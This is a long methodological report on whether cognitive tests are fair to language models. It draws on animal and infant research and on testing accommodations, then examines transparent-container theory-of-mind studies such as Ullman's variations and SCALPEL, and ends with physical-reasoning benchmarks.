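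The mark test checks whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. A researcher puts a mark where the animal can see it only in the mirror, then watches whether the animal uses the mirror to touch the mark. Two elephants had failed to show self-recognition in an earlier study, which used a fairly small mirror well out of reach of their trunks. For *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006), Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss built a mirror 244 centimetres square and let three elephants touch it. They also put an invisible mark, made of nearly the same paint, on the other side of each elephant's head to control for smell and feel.

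On the first day, an elephant named Happy touched her head at or near the visible mark 12 times, either at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. She never touched the area of the invisible mark. The other two elephants touched neither mark, and Happy ignored her marks on later days. This is weak evidence that elephants in general pass the test, although fewer than half of chimpanzees pass in some studies. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that a spot of paint may not matter to an animal that throws mud over itself. If so, the elephants had little motivation to touch the mark, and the bigger mirror did not change that.

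They changed the mirror's size and the elephants' access to it at the same time, so their experiment doesn't show which change mattered. This makes the earlier failure harder to explain, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from Happy's success, because a bigger mirror won't help an animal find paint on her head if she doesn't understand mirrors.

### How many conditions to vary

A subject that still fails after the tester removes one obstacle may face others. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, addressed this problem for comparisons between distant species. Nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how to find a worm that appeals to a goldfish exactly as much as a food pellet appeals to a rat. Bitterman therefore advised researchers to vary the conditions systematically, instead of trying to equalise them, and see whether the difference between the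 species persists.

One of his examples concerns how long animals keep trying after rewards stop. Rats rewarded on only half of their trials typically keep trying for longer than rats rewarded every time. In an experiment with African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, those rewarded every time kept trying for longer. The fish are unlikely to have differed from the rats just because they were less hungry, since the experiment tested fish at two levels of hunger and got the same result with both.

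A thorough researcher would do the same for every combination of conditions that might matter. Eight conditions with three settings each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Bitterman accepted that researchers can only sample them. His rule was that the wider the range of circumstances in which one animal shows an effect and another doesn't, the more plausible it is that the second animal lacks it.

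The rule also requires the first animal to show the effect reliably. Rats that practise a choice long after mastering it sometimes learn the reverse choice more easily, but most experiments on rats don't find this effect. Bitterman therefore gave little weight to two experiments in which fish failed to show it. Similarly, a language model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability if subjects known to have the ability also fail about half the time.

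Euan Macphail objected that there is no finite list of conditions that might matter, so nobody could rule them all out. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote this objection and reply that some conditions are much more relevant than others. Their best example is a matching task for pigeons. The bird sees a sample, such as a circle, and then must choose which of two shapes matches it. A bird that has learned the idea of matching should succeed with new stimuli, such as colours, without learning the task again. Monkeys succeeded, but early studies found little good evidence that pigeons could.

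Then researchers found that pigeons succeeded with new stimuli if they had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before choosing. Pigeons that had to peck it once or not at all still failed. A later research team also required 20 pecks, but its pigeons succeeded only when trained with three stimuli instead of two. With two stimuli, there are only four arrangements of the sample and options to memorise, but with three there are 12. After both changes, the pigeons did as well as monkeys that had needed neither. Like the monkeys, they failed a test with two new shapes.

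Neither change tells a pigeon which new stimulus matches the sample. But both came during training, so they may have led the pigeons to learn a rule they wouldn't have learned otherwise. The experiment shows that pigeons can learn to match, but the birds in the early studies may have lacked the ability. Similarly, a language model's pass after extra training shows what such a network can learn, whereas a pass by the unchanged model on a better question is evidence of what it had already learned.

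Colombo and Scarf conclude that nonhuman vertebrates differ mainly in how carefully a tester has to arrange the conditions for them. Even if that overstates pigeons' abilities, how much help a subject needs is informative, and a tester should report it with the score.

### Looking and reaching

Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it. He concluded that they don't yet understand hidden objects still exist. But searching also requires a baby to plan and carry out a reach.

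In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds without requiring them to reach. The babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. As the screen rose, it hid the box. It then either stopped against the box or, through a trick, kept going through the space the box should have filled. The babies looked longer at the impossible movement, although they had already seen the screen swing that far many times. Baillargeon later reported similar results for some babies as young as three and a half months.

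Critics replied that a longer look might mean only that the babies preferred what they saw. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues reported that babies of about five and a half months looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box, perhaps because it involved more movement. Baillargeon's control experiments, with nothing in the way of the screen, had shown no such preference. The results conflict, so the drawbridge experiment alone is weak evidence that babies reason about hidden objects.

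Yuko Munakata and colleagues found another way to test whether reaching was the obstacle. They taught seven-month-olds to get a distant toy by pulling a towel, then put either a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. The babies had to do the same thing in both cases, but they got the toy more often when they could see it, so difficulty with the action can't fully explain their failures with hidden toys. The researchers proposed that a baby's memory of a hidden object is at first strong enough to affect where she looks but too weak to guide what she does.

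A tester can use this design with language models by keeping the suspected obstacle and removing the need for the target ability. If the model passes, the obstacle alone can't explain the earlier failure. Munakata's proposal also complicates the idea that the easiest version of a test reveals the true ability. A model that gives the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one may have the ability, but too weakly to use it.

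### Apes, children and an inflated picture of people

Christophe Boesch, who had studied wild chimpanzees for decades, argued in 2007 that experiments comparing apes with children favoured the children. A child typically sat near a parent and dealt with a member of her own species, while an ape sat behind a barrier and dealt with a human. Boesch also thought that captivity had deprived the apes of normal experience, and that middle-class Western children were a poor sample of humanity. He did not accept that such experiments could show which abilities are uniquely human.

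Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, whose research he had criticised, replied in 2008 that controls within the experiments dealt with most of these differences. If an ape fails a task about another individual's intentions but passes a task about tools behind the same barrier, with the same experimenter, the barrier can't fully explain the failure. They also disputed that captive apes were mentally impoverished.

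Their reply works for obstacles that affect both tasks equally, but it is less convincing if an obstacle affects only one. For example, an ape might find human gestures hard to read, which would hurt its performance in a task about a human's intentions but not in a tool-use task. The same problem arises when a language model passes a control task and then fails a task with an extra demand, so a control task is useful only if it contains the obstacle the critic has in mind.

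Comparisons can also be unfair because the tester overestimates people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", and Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, give two examples from animal research. Children don't reliably bend a wire into a hook on their own until they are 8 to 10, though researchers tend to assume the task is simple for humans. Researchers have also judged that an animal doesn't understand a trap if it avoids one that can't work, such as a hole in the top of a tube. Some human adults avoid that trap too, though they know things don't fall upwards.

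Voudouris and colleagues measured human performance instead of assuming it. They gave 40 tasks adapted from animal research, presented as a computer game, to 52 children aged 6 to 10, and compared the children's scores with those of 30 AI agents from a 2019 competition. The children did about as well as the agents at simple navigation and much better at finding hidden objects and taking detours. Both groups did poorly with tools. Without the children's scores, a researcher could have mistaken the agents' trouble with tools for a difference between machines and people. The agents are now old, but researchers can still make this kind of mistake wherever benchmark writers guess what people would answer. Ying and colleagues found that such guesses can be far from people's actual answers.

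### Accommodation, modification and the differential boost

Schools and examination boards have to decide which changes to a test they will allow. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, distinguish accommodations from modifications. An accommodation, such as large print in a history exam, keeps the measured ability the same, so the scores remain comparable with those from the standard version. A modification, such as a calculator in a test of long division, changes the ability measured, so the scores mean something different. The same calculator might be an accommodation in a physics exam.

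The interaction hypothesis can be used to check whether a change to a test removes an obstacle or makes the test easier in general. It predicts that an accommodation will raise the scores of pupils who face the obstacle and won't change the scores of pupils who don't face it. If everybody's score rises, the change may have made the test easier in general. A weaker version, the differential boost, predicts only that pupils who face the obstacle will gain more than the others.

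In a 2005 review, Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li found that extra time, one of the most common accommodations, tended to raise scores for pupils with and without disabilities, but generally more for those with disabilities. This counts against the strict hypothesis and fits the weaker one. A time limit may be an obstacle for nearly everyone, so a gain among pupils without disabilities doesn't prove that extra time is unfair.

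But an unfair aid can also produce a differential boost. Suppose a school uses word problems to test addition and tries two kinds of help. One teacher reads the problems aloud. Another reads them aloud and also tells the pupils which numbers to add and when to carry. These invented scores show what might happen:

| Pupils | No help | Reading aloud | Reading aloud with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can add, read poorly | 40% | 85% | 92% |
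| Can add, read well | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| Can't add, read well | 15% | 15% | 70% |

With the hints, poor readers who can add gain 52 points, while good readers who can add have little room to improve and gain 7. A researcher who compared only these two groups would find a large differential boost and might wrongly approve the hints. Measuring the gains in log odds, as Hu and Frank did for their demand gap, doesn't remove the problem, since the gains are then 2.85 and 0.95. Including pupils who can't add would reveal the mistake, because the hints raise their score from 15% to 70%, while reading aloud doesn't change it.

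### A criterion for prompts

The example suggests that a sentence added to a language model's prompt is fair if it removes an obstacle and doesn't help a subject that lacks the target ability. The educational standards concern people, and applying the idea to prompts is this report's proposal, not an established method.

The instruction to reply with C or N, which Hu and colleagues added to the grammar test, seems fair. It specifies the form of the answer without revealing which sentences are grammatical. Davinci3 still scored near chance with it, as expected if it gave nothing away. Reminding a model that Sally didn't see the marble move is unfair, because the reminder does some of the reasoning for the model.

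The criterion is hard to apply without a subject known to lack the ability. A model that fails other tests may not be such a subject, because it might have failed them for other reasons. The tester can instead use a simple program that follows a fixed rule, or leave the story out of the prompt, as in sceptical testing.

Matched questions provide another check. Suppose each false-belief story has a true-belief twin. A subject that can't tell the twins apart names the original location with the same probability, *q*, in both. It is right with probability *q* in the false-belief story and 1 − *q* in the twin, so its average accuracy is

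[*q* + (1 − *q*)] / 2 = 1/2

whatever *q* is. Adding the same sentence to both stories can change *q*, but it can't change the average. If the average rises above one half by more than luck would explain, the subject must be responding to some difference between the stories.

This check catches only crude help. The instruction "Pay attention to who is in the room" applies equally to both stories, but it could raise the average score of a model that can follow people's movements but doesn't know why they matter. If the target ability includes knowing that people who miss an event may be wrong about it, the instruction supplies part of that ability. The tester then has to judge the instruction's content as well as its effect on the scores.

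Abilities also come in degrees, so a sentence that helps a weak model may have removed an obstacle to the little ability the model has. A gain among weak models is a reason to examine the sentence more closely, but it doesn't prove the sentence unfair. A gain when the story is missing would be much stronger evidence of unfairness, because the model would have nothing to reason about.

### Reading a reading test aloud

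Having a teacher read a reading test aloud is a hard case for both the differential boost and the new criterion. In 2014, Heather Buzick and Elizabeth Stone combined earlier studies and found that reading aloud raised reading test scores for pupils with and without disabilities, with larger gains for those with disabilities. On mathematics tests, the average gains were small for both groups.

Reading aloud is therefore a good accommodation for a reading test by the standard of differential boost. This is odd if the test is meant to measure whether pupils can turn print into words. A pupil who can't do that but understands speech well could go from a very low score to a high one because the teacher does all the reading. Reading aloud fails the proposed criterion because it helps a pupil who lacks the target ability.

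If the test is meant to measure how well pupils understand a text, the criterion has to be applied to a different pupil, one who can pronounce every word but doesn't follow the argument. Hearing the text read aloud shouldn't help her much. Reading aloud can then be a fair accommodation for a dyslexic pupil, whose trouble with print is an obstacle the school doesn't want to measure.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, doesn't allow anyone to read its reading passages aloud, because it treats reading print as part of the ability being tested. A teacher who wants to know whether a dyslexic pupil can follow a complicated story has good reason to allow it. The criterion doesn't determine which ability to measure. But if testers report a pupil's scores both with and without someone reading the passages aloud, people who define reading differently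 can each use the score that fits their definition.

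## Physical common sense inside a test of mind-reading: the transparent container

In 2023, language models that could predict a character's mistaken belief about what was in a bag of popcorn failed when the bag was transparent. Researchers had a similar argument about why. Some concluded that the models had never understood beliefs. Others thought the models might understand beliefs but not realise that someone who reads the label on a transparent bag also sees what is in it.

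### From crayon boxes to popcorn

In the unexpected-contents test, an experimenter shows a child a familiar container, such as a crayon box, and reveals that it holds something else, such as sweets. The experimenter then asks what another person, who hasn't looked inside, will think is in the box. The right answer is crayons, so the child has to set aside what she knows. Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer published a study in 1987 that used this test with three-year-olds.

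Researchers also use a version in which the other person is right. In *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, experimenters showed children that an M&Ms box contained a key, took the key out and poured in M&Ms. They then asked whether someone who had never seen inside the box would expect candy or a key. A child who assumes that people who haven't looked must be wrong would answer "a key".

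Kosinski turned the test into text. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, but she reads the label. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports how GPT-3.5, the best model Kosinski tested, completed three sentences about her. When Sam opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. When the sentence was about what she believed was in the bag, it gave "chocolate" 99%. The third sentence tested her belief indirectly. After reading that Sam is delighted to have found the bag, the model had to complete "She loves eating", and it gave "chocolate" 82%.

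Kosinski later made his test stricter. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he matched each false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and added reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a set only if it solved all eight stories. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20% of the sets and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) still asked for more controls, for example to rule out associative learning.

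### Ullman's transparent bag

Ullman changed Kosinski's story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic, and he added that you could see what was inside. Sam should now believe that the bag contains popcorn, regardless of the label, but GPT-3.5 assigned a 95% probability to "chocolate".

On the indirect question, though, the model gave the right answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58%, against 36% for "chocolate". So its most likely answers were that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate and that she was delighted because she loved popcorn. Ullman had at first reported that the model got the indirect question wrong too. He traced the discrepancy to an extra space in his original prompt, which made "chocolate" the more probable answer. Because a stray space can reverse the model's answer, that answer is poor evidence about whether the model understood Sam.

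GPT-3.5 also failed three versions with an opaque bag. In one, Sam couldn't read. In another, a friend she trusted had told her that the bag contained popcorn. In the third, Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. The model's answer was still that she believed the bag contained chocolate, with probabilities of 98%, 97% and 87%. These stories don't involve transparency, so difficulty understanding transparency can explain only some of Ullman's results. However, he tested one model on a handful of stories, and SCALPEL, the main follow-up experiment, covered only the transparent version.

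Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small products. He also thinks researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, because people are too ready to see minds in things that have none, such as the wind.

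The multiplication example works only if the altered story is a harder test of the same ability. 213 × 261 requires only multiplication, but the story with the transparent bag also requires the model to work out what Sam can see. Ullman's argument is therefore much stronger if working out what people see is part of theory of mind.

He also assumed that people would find his changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency.

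### The SCALPEL experiment

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out where the models went wrong. Their method, SCALPEL (Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae), is to take a question that a model gets wrong and add a few words that supply one of the steps needed to answer it. If the score rises, the model had probably failed to take that step by itself.

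Pi and colleagues used the transparent-container stories of Shapira and colleagues, on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each scored 18.8%. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues preregistered the study, putting their planned analysis on record in advance. They gave no worked examples, though each prompt began with an unrelated question in a similar format. They also swapped the contents and the label, in case some foods go more naturally with some containers.

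They asked each model each question 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the share of right answers to estimate how likely the model was to answer correctly. There were 14 stories, so each percentage below is based on 280 answers.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| a "transparent" container (original) | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| a "see-through" container | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| a transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 18.9% | 20.4% |
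| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container "and recognizes what is inside" | 54.3% | 89.6% |

(For GPT-4 and "anyone can see inside of", the 2024 version has 18.35%. The figure here comes from a 2025 version and fits the test statistic of zero that both versions report.)

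Guessing would score 50%, so both models started far below chance. Neither phrase about transparency made a significant difference to either model. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped both, but they still chose the label more than half the time. This addition helped in either order, which counts against the idea that the models simply favour whatever the story mentioned last. When the story also said that Anna recognised the contents, GPT-4 got nearly 90% right, while GPT-3.5 only just passed 50%.

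A few odd stories can't explain GPT-4's improvement. In the version published with the Cognitive Science Society in 2025, Pi and colleagues report gains in 13 of the 14 stories, although the 13 include one that GPT-4 had always got right. Without that story, GPT-4's original accuracy was only about 14%.

### Which step was missing?

To answer correctly, a model has to get from the container to Anna's taste in food:

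1. The container is transparent, so its contents are visible.
2. Anna reads the label, so she is looking at the container and sees the ice cream.
3. She recognises it as ice cream.
4. So she believes that the container holds ice cream, despite the label.
5. She is delighted to have found it, so she must love ice cream.

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models' problem was inferring that someone who reads the label also sees and recognises what is inside, rather than transparency itself. This is surprising because transparency is the most obvious piece of physical knowledge in the story. It also counts against the explanation in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that models struggle because they have never seen a transparent bag. If that were the main problem, telling them that anyone could see inside should have helped.

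However, the results don't quite show that the models understood transparency. A model that understood neither transparency nor what follows from looking at something would get much the same scores as GPT-4. A phrase about transparency alone wouldn't help it, because it would still be missing the later steps. But "recognizes what is inside" would help it a great deal, because someone who recognises the contents must have been able to see them. In 2025, Pi and colleagues acknowledged that the models might not fully understand the word "transparent".

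A version with an opaque container would help settle this. Anna should still believe the label if she only looks at an opaque container. If adding "she looks at the container" shifted a model's answers towards "ice cream" as much as it did with a transparent container, that shift would not depend on whether she could see inside.

### Was "recognizes" a hint?

The word "recognizes" may also have given the answer away. In 2024, Pi and colleagues themselves worried that it was too obvious a hint, because it refers directly to Anna's state of mind. If Anna recognises the ice cream, she knows what is in the container, and the model only has to infer that she likes it. The hint is similar to reminding a model that Sally didn't see the marble move.

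For the 2025 version, Pi and colleagues added two controls. They ran these only on GPT-4, because the version of GPT-3.5 they had used was no longer available. They designed the controls after seeing the first results, so they didn't preregister them. In one control, Anna looks at the container "and recognizes what it says", which is about as long as the original hint and contains the same verb. GPT-4 scored 27.1%. In the other, she looks at the container "and visualizes what is inside", which mentions her state of mind but was meant to leave out the crucial step. GPT-4 scored 55.7%. Pi and colleagues conclude that the extra length and the mention of a mental state explain only part of the improvement.

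Both controls include the statement that Anna looks at the container, so the 40.4% that GPT-4 scored with that statement alone is a better baseline than the original 20.4%. From there, adding that Anna recognises what the label says lowered the score by 13 points, adding that she visualises the contents raised it by 15, and adding that she recognises the contents raised it by 49. Each time, the answer moved towards whatever the added words were about. This would happen if GPT-4 was reasoning about what Anna knew, but also if it tended to name whatever the added words emphasised. "Visualizes" is also an awkward control, because someone who has just read "jam" might well visualise jam.

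The "recognizes" sentence raised GPT-4's score by 69 points and GPT-3.5's by 32. This looks like a differential boost, but nobody has established that GPT-4 could track beliefs and GPT-3.5 couldn't, so GPT-4 may just have been better at using the hint.

The study lacks a set of stories that contain the same words but in which the label gives the right answer. For example, the container could be opaque, and Anna's brother, who filled it, could look at it and recognise what is inside. Anna reads only the label, so she should still expect jam. A program that named the contents whenever it found the word "recognizes" would get all of these stories wrong and all the transparent ones right, for an average of 50%. If GPT-4 had scored about 90% on both sets, we could be much more confident that it was keeping track of what Anna knew.

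Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 wasn't just matching patterns. Their added sentences make the stories no more similar to Kosinski's originals, so similarity to training examples is unlikely to explain the improvement. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't only spotting a familiar plot and naming the label, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut of naming whatever a character recognises.

### Does working out what people see belong to theory of mind?

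Even if the missing control had shown that GPT-4 could reason about Anna's beliefs given what she had recognised, researchers could still disagree about whether its original failure was a failure of theory of mind.

The 2024 abstract suggests that the failures could reflect a lack of general common sense "rather than a failure to represent mental states". This suggestion has some merit. Someone who mistakes a one-way mirror for ordinary glass will be wrong about who can see whom, even though she may understand people perfectly well.

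The 2025 version is more guarded. In the abstract, Pi and colleagues conclude that the models go beyond mere pattern matching but "still fall short of robust human-like ToM". In the discussion, they say that inferring recognition from looking is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind should be able to do it. They made a similar point in the 2024 discussion, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Both versions end with the warning that a model can fail a theory-of-mind test without lacking the capacity altogether.

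The guarded conclusion fits the results better. Once a model has the information that the container is transparent and that Anna looks at it, the remaining inference is about people rather than physical properties, namely that someone who looks at ice cream usually knows that it is ice cream. The original test with the crayon box depends on a similar inference, since the child has to realise that someone who hasn't looked inside won't know about the sweets. If inferences from seeing to knowing weren't part of theory of mind, the standard test wouldn't measure theory of mind either.

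A researcher may want to measure only a narrower ability, predicting what people will do or feel from what they are known to believe. That researcher can fairly tell the model what Anna sees and recognises, and the added sentence is then an accommodation. If the aim is to measure theory of mind as a whole, the same sentence is a modification. In either case, results from the transparent and opaque versions of Anna's story shouldn't be averaged together, because the average would hide which inferences the model can make.

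### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree largely because they mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. In their notation, a person observes an action *A* and uses some computation *f* to infer a mental state *M*, while a model uses *f*′ to infer *M*′:

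*f*(*A*) = *M*, *f*′(*A*) = *M*′

Some researchers credit a model with a theory of mind if its answers match people's (*M* = *M*′). Others also require the model to reach those answers the way people do (*f* = *f*′). Hu, Sosa and Ullman take the second view. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mark test without recognising itself, but the test could still be valid for people. The example also answers Kosinski's dilemma that if models pass the standard tests, either they have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure one.

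GPT-4's 20% on the original transparent stories is a problem to the extent that people do better, even if all we care about is whether its answers match theirs. If we care about how it computes those answers, it also matters that it needed an added sentence to reach 90%. If people infer what a character knows from what the character looks at, without having the link spelled out, GPT-4 was probably doing something different, even when it scored 90%.

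But nobody knows what *f* is. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe several proposals. People may use a theory of how mental states cause actions to reason backwards from an action, imagine themselves making the other person's decision, or go directly from visible features to mental states. Until we know which is right, we can't easily show that a model's method differs from ours. Anyone who accepts Millière and Rathkopf's case for unhuman methods will also question whether the methods need to match.

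Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend testing whether a model's success carries over to new situations in the way a particular theory predicts. One of their examples is BigToM, a benchmark based on the causal links between what characters perceive, believe and do. Researchers who follow this recommendation still judge a model by its answers, so in practice it mainly changes which questions they ask. BigToM also treats perception as part of theory of mind, which supports the guarded reading of SCALPEL.

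Ullman and his co-authors are more cautious about the transparent bag than he was in 2023. They write that if a model fails because it can't interpret the word "transparent", or can't apply the idea to a social situation, we should hesitate to blame a lack of theory of mind. They want testers to state what else a test demands, include controls that check whether the model can meet those demands, and measure how people do instead of assuming that they succeed.

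They also suggest an obstacle that SCALPEL didn't test. A child who watches puppets can ignore a label, but a reader expects a writer to mention a label only if it matters. Kosinski's stories introduce the label with "yet", which may lead a reader to expect that somebody will be misled. If this explains some of the failures, those failures come from expectations about how people tell stories rather than from problems with physics or theory of mind.

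### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models may have trained on Ullman's published stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all reason at length before answering, and also tested Claude with its reasoning turned off.

One story is about a see-through shoe box that contains toys but has "nike shoes" on its label. GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning got full marks on both questions about it. Grok-3-mini got full marks on one and half marks on the other, and Claude without reasoning got half marks on both. (A model could earn half marks by correcting a wrong answer when asked to explain it.)

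The reasoning models did much worse when an object moved between transparent containers. Adu puts a flower in a clear plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see where it is. Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero on both questions, and GPT-5 got half marks. But GPT-5 was almost perfect on a false-belief test with red and blue containers in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it doesn't seem to have trouble with false beliefs in general.

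De Haan and colleagues suggest that the flower story is hard because it requires picturing the scene. But the shoe box story seems to require this too, and most of the models passed that test. The shoe box story explicitly states that you can see what is inside, whereas in the flower story the model has to work that out. The flower story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which makes it look like an ordinary false-belief test. In a similar story, where the flower sits on top of a suitcase in plain view, Claude's reasoning summary called the problem "a classic false belief task" and gave the answer that would be right for one, which suggests Claude was following the familiar plot.

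This evidence is thin because there was only one story for each alteration and there were no human participants. It is also slightly odd to ask where Adu "will look", since he can see the flower as soon as he looks around the room. A version in which Adu looks at the aquarium and recognises the flower would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have published results for SCALPEL's added wordings on any model from 2025 or 2026.

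## Physical reasoning as the ability under test

In the story of the transparent container, models may have failed a question about beliefs because they knew too little about the physical world. Other tests target physical reasoning itself, which is the ability to predict how objects will move, whether they will break or fit, and what someone can do with them. Many researchers expect language models to do badly at this because they have never handled an object. Is it fair to test a model on a skill that the tester already thinks it lacks?

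### What a failure is evidence about

Whether a test of physical reasoning is fair to a language model depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Suppose a company wants a model to plan a kitchen robot's movements, and the model can't predict which stacks of plates will fall. This failure is fair evidence that the model is bad at predicting falls and that the robot shouldn't put away plates. It is not evidence that the model can't tell what the robot's owner wants, which is a different ability. Expecting the model to fail doesn't make the test unfair, any more than a driving test is unfair to someone the examiner expects to fail. The expectation may also be out of date, which is a good reason to run the test.

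If the model fails because it can't make out the plates in a photograph, a researcher who studies physical reasoning should give it a clearer description. The company should count the failure, because the robot will have to see the plates through a camera.

If we know nothing else about a model, a bad score on physical reasoning is some reason to suspect that it is weak in general. In people, abilities tend to be correlated, so a child who is far behind her classmates in predicting what objects will do may well be behind in other ways too. As with theory of mind, a correlation among people may not hold among models, but this one does to some extent. In Kearns's leaderboard data, models that did well on one subtask tended to do well on the others, partly because they were bigger. Once we have a model's scores on questions about people, those are much better evidence of its social ability than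 its physical score is.

Even in people, physical reasoning may be partly separate from other abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests aimed at a network for physical reasoning that neuroimaging studies have identified in the human brain. (Separate brain networks don't rule out correlated scores, since poor sleep or a bad school could affect both.)

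Another objection is that a system trained on text is being asked about a world it has never experienced. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, point out that people build their understanding of the physical world through countless interactions with objects. A lack of such experience could explain why a model lacks the skill, but the model still lacks it. The objection works better against the stronger conclusion that such a network could never learn physical reasoning, because testing an inexperienced subject can't establish that. Its premise is also weaker than it used to be, since text contains a lot of information about dropped glasses and overfull buckets, and the leading models of 2026 also accept images.

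### Three media

Testers pose physical problems to models in words, in pictures or in a simulated world, and each medium adds its own demands.

| Medium | What goes in | What testers score | Demands the medium adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal puzzle | a short story and a question | the answer chosen or written | turning words back into a scene, noticing a decisive phrase |
| Image or video | a picture or clip and a question | a prediction or judgement in words | reading sizes and positions from pixels, finding the important moment in a clip |
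| Simulated world | a new image after each action | rewards collected before time runs out | issuing movement commands, aiming, looking around |

Putting a problem into words can also make it easier, because the writer has already picked out the objects that matter. Mecattaf and colleagues cite a question about how to make an outdoor pillow, which offers a choice between blowing into a rubbish bag and blowing into a tin can. The question names the bag, so the model doesn't have to find it in a cluttered garage. Mecattaf and colleagues argue that in a simulated world the wording of the prompt is less likely to reveal what the test is about.

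### Stories about objects and people

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues gave physical and social puzzles to four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini) and to 147 people. Each puzzle is a short story with a question and four possible answers. In one story, somebody either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, which affects whether it breaks. The two versions differ by a few words and have the same four answers. Experts wrote 24 templates without help from a language model, and software turned them into 5,760 questions by varying names, objects and filler text.

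On the control versions of the simpler stories, people scored about 86%. GPT-4o scored about 2 percentage points lower, not a significant difference, and the other models scored 9 to 12 points lower than people. When the versions that required the target inference were included, GPT-4o scored 3.4 points lower than people (*p* = 0.022).

The gap between models and people depended on the kind of inference. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to people when a story required reasoning about what an object does, what someone intends or how someone feels.

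| Model | Object function | Intentions | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13 | −10 | +13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −19 | +7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −10 | −23 | +7 |
| o3-mini | −14 | −28 | +15 |

(The paper lists the −28 as a second figure for GPT-4.1-mini, but it presumably belongs to o3-mini.) The differences for the remaining types (beliefs, what objects are made of, and where and when things happen) varied from model to model. Every model's score fell on one physical type and one social type and rose on another social type, which doesn't fit the idea that language models are good with people and bad with objects. It also counts against inferring a model's social ability from its physical score, because even the scores for two kinds of social inference moved in opposite directions.

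Some stories required two inferences, for example whether the ornament breaks and whether its owner will be upset. People found these harder and scored about 70% on the control versions. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the format may have lowered people's scores, since a reader has to notice small details such as whether a character was watching or looking away. People might do better with a video of the same events. Multiple-choice text is a familiar format for models, so Prunty and colleagues regard the models' scores as a likely upper bound on their abilities.

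They also tested prerequisites. All four models correctly answered 96% of the questions about what a story said, but only 59% to 77% of those about background knowledge, such as which objects are fragile. GPT-4o had the lowest knowledge score but the best results on the main test, which is odd if the main test depends on that knowledge. It may have too readily chosen an extra option in the prerequisite questions, "There is not enough information to know". Human scores would have been a useful comparison, but Prunty and colleagues didn't give people these questions because they assumed adults would find them too easy, which is the sort of untested assumption that leads to anthropofabulation.

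### Worlds in which the model acts

Voudouris and colleagues gave children and AI agents a computer game, Animal-AI, in which the player steers a ball around a walled arena to collect coloured "food". Some tasks only require steering. In others, the food is behind a transparent wall, has rolled out of sight or is on top of a post. Averaged over the 40 tasks, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%.

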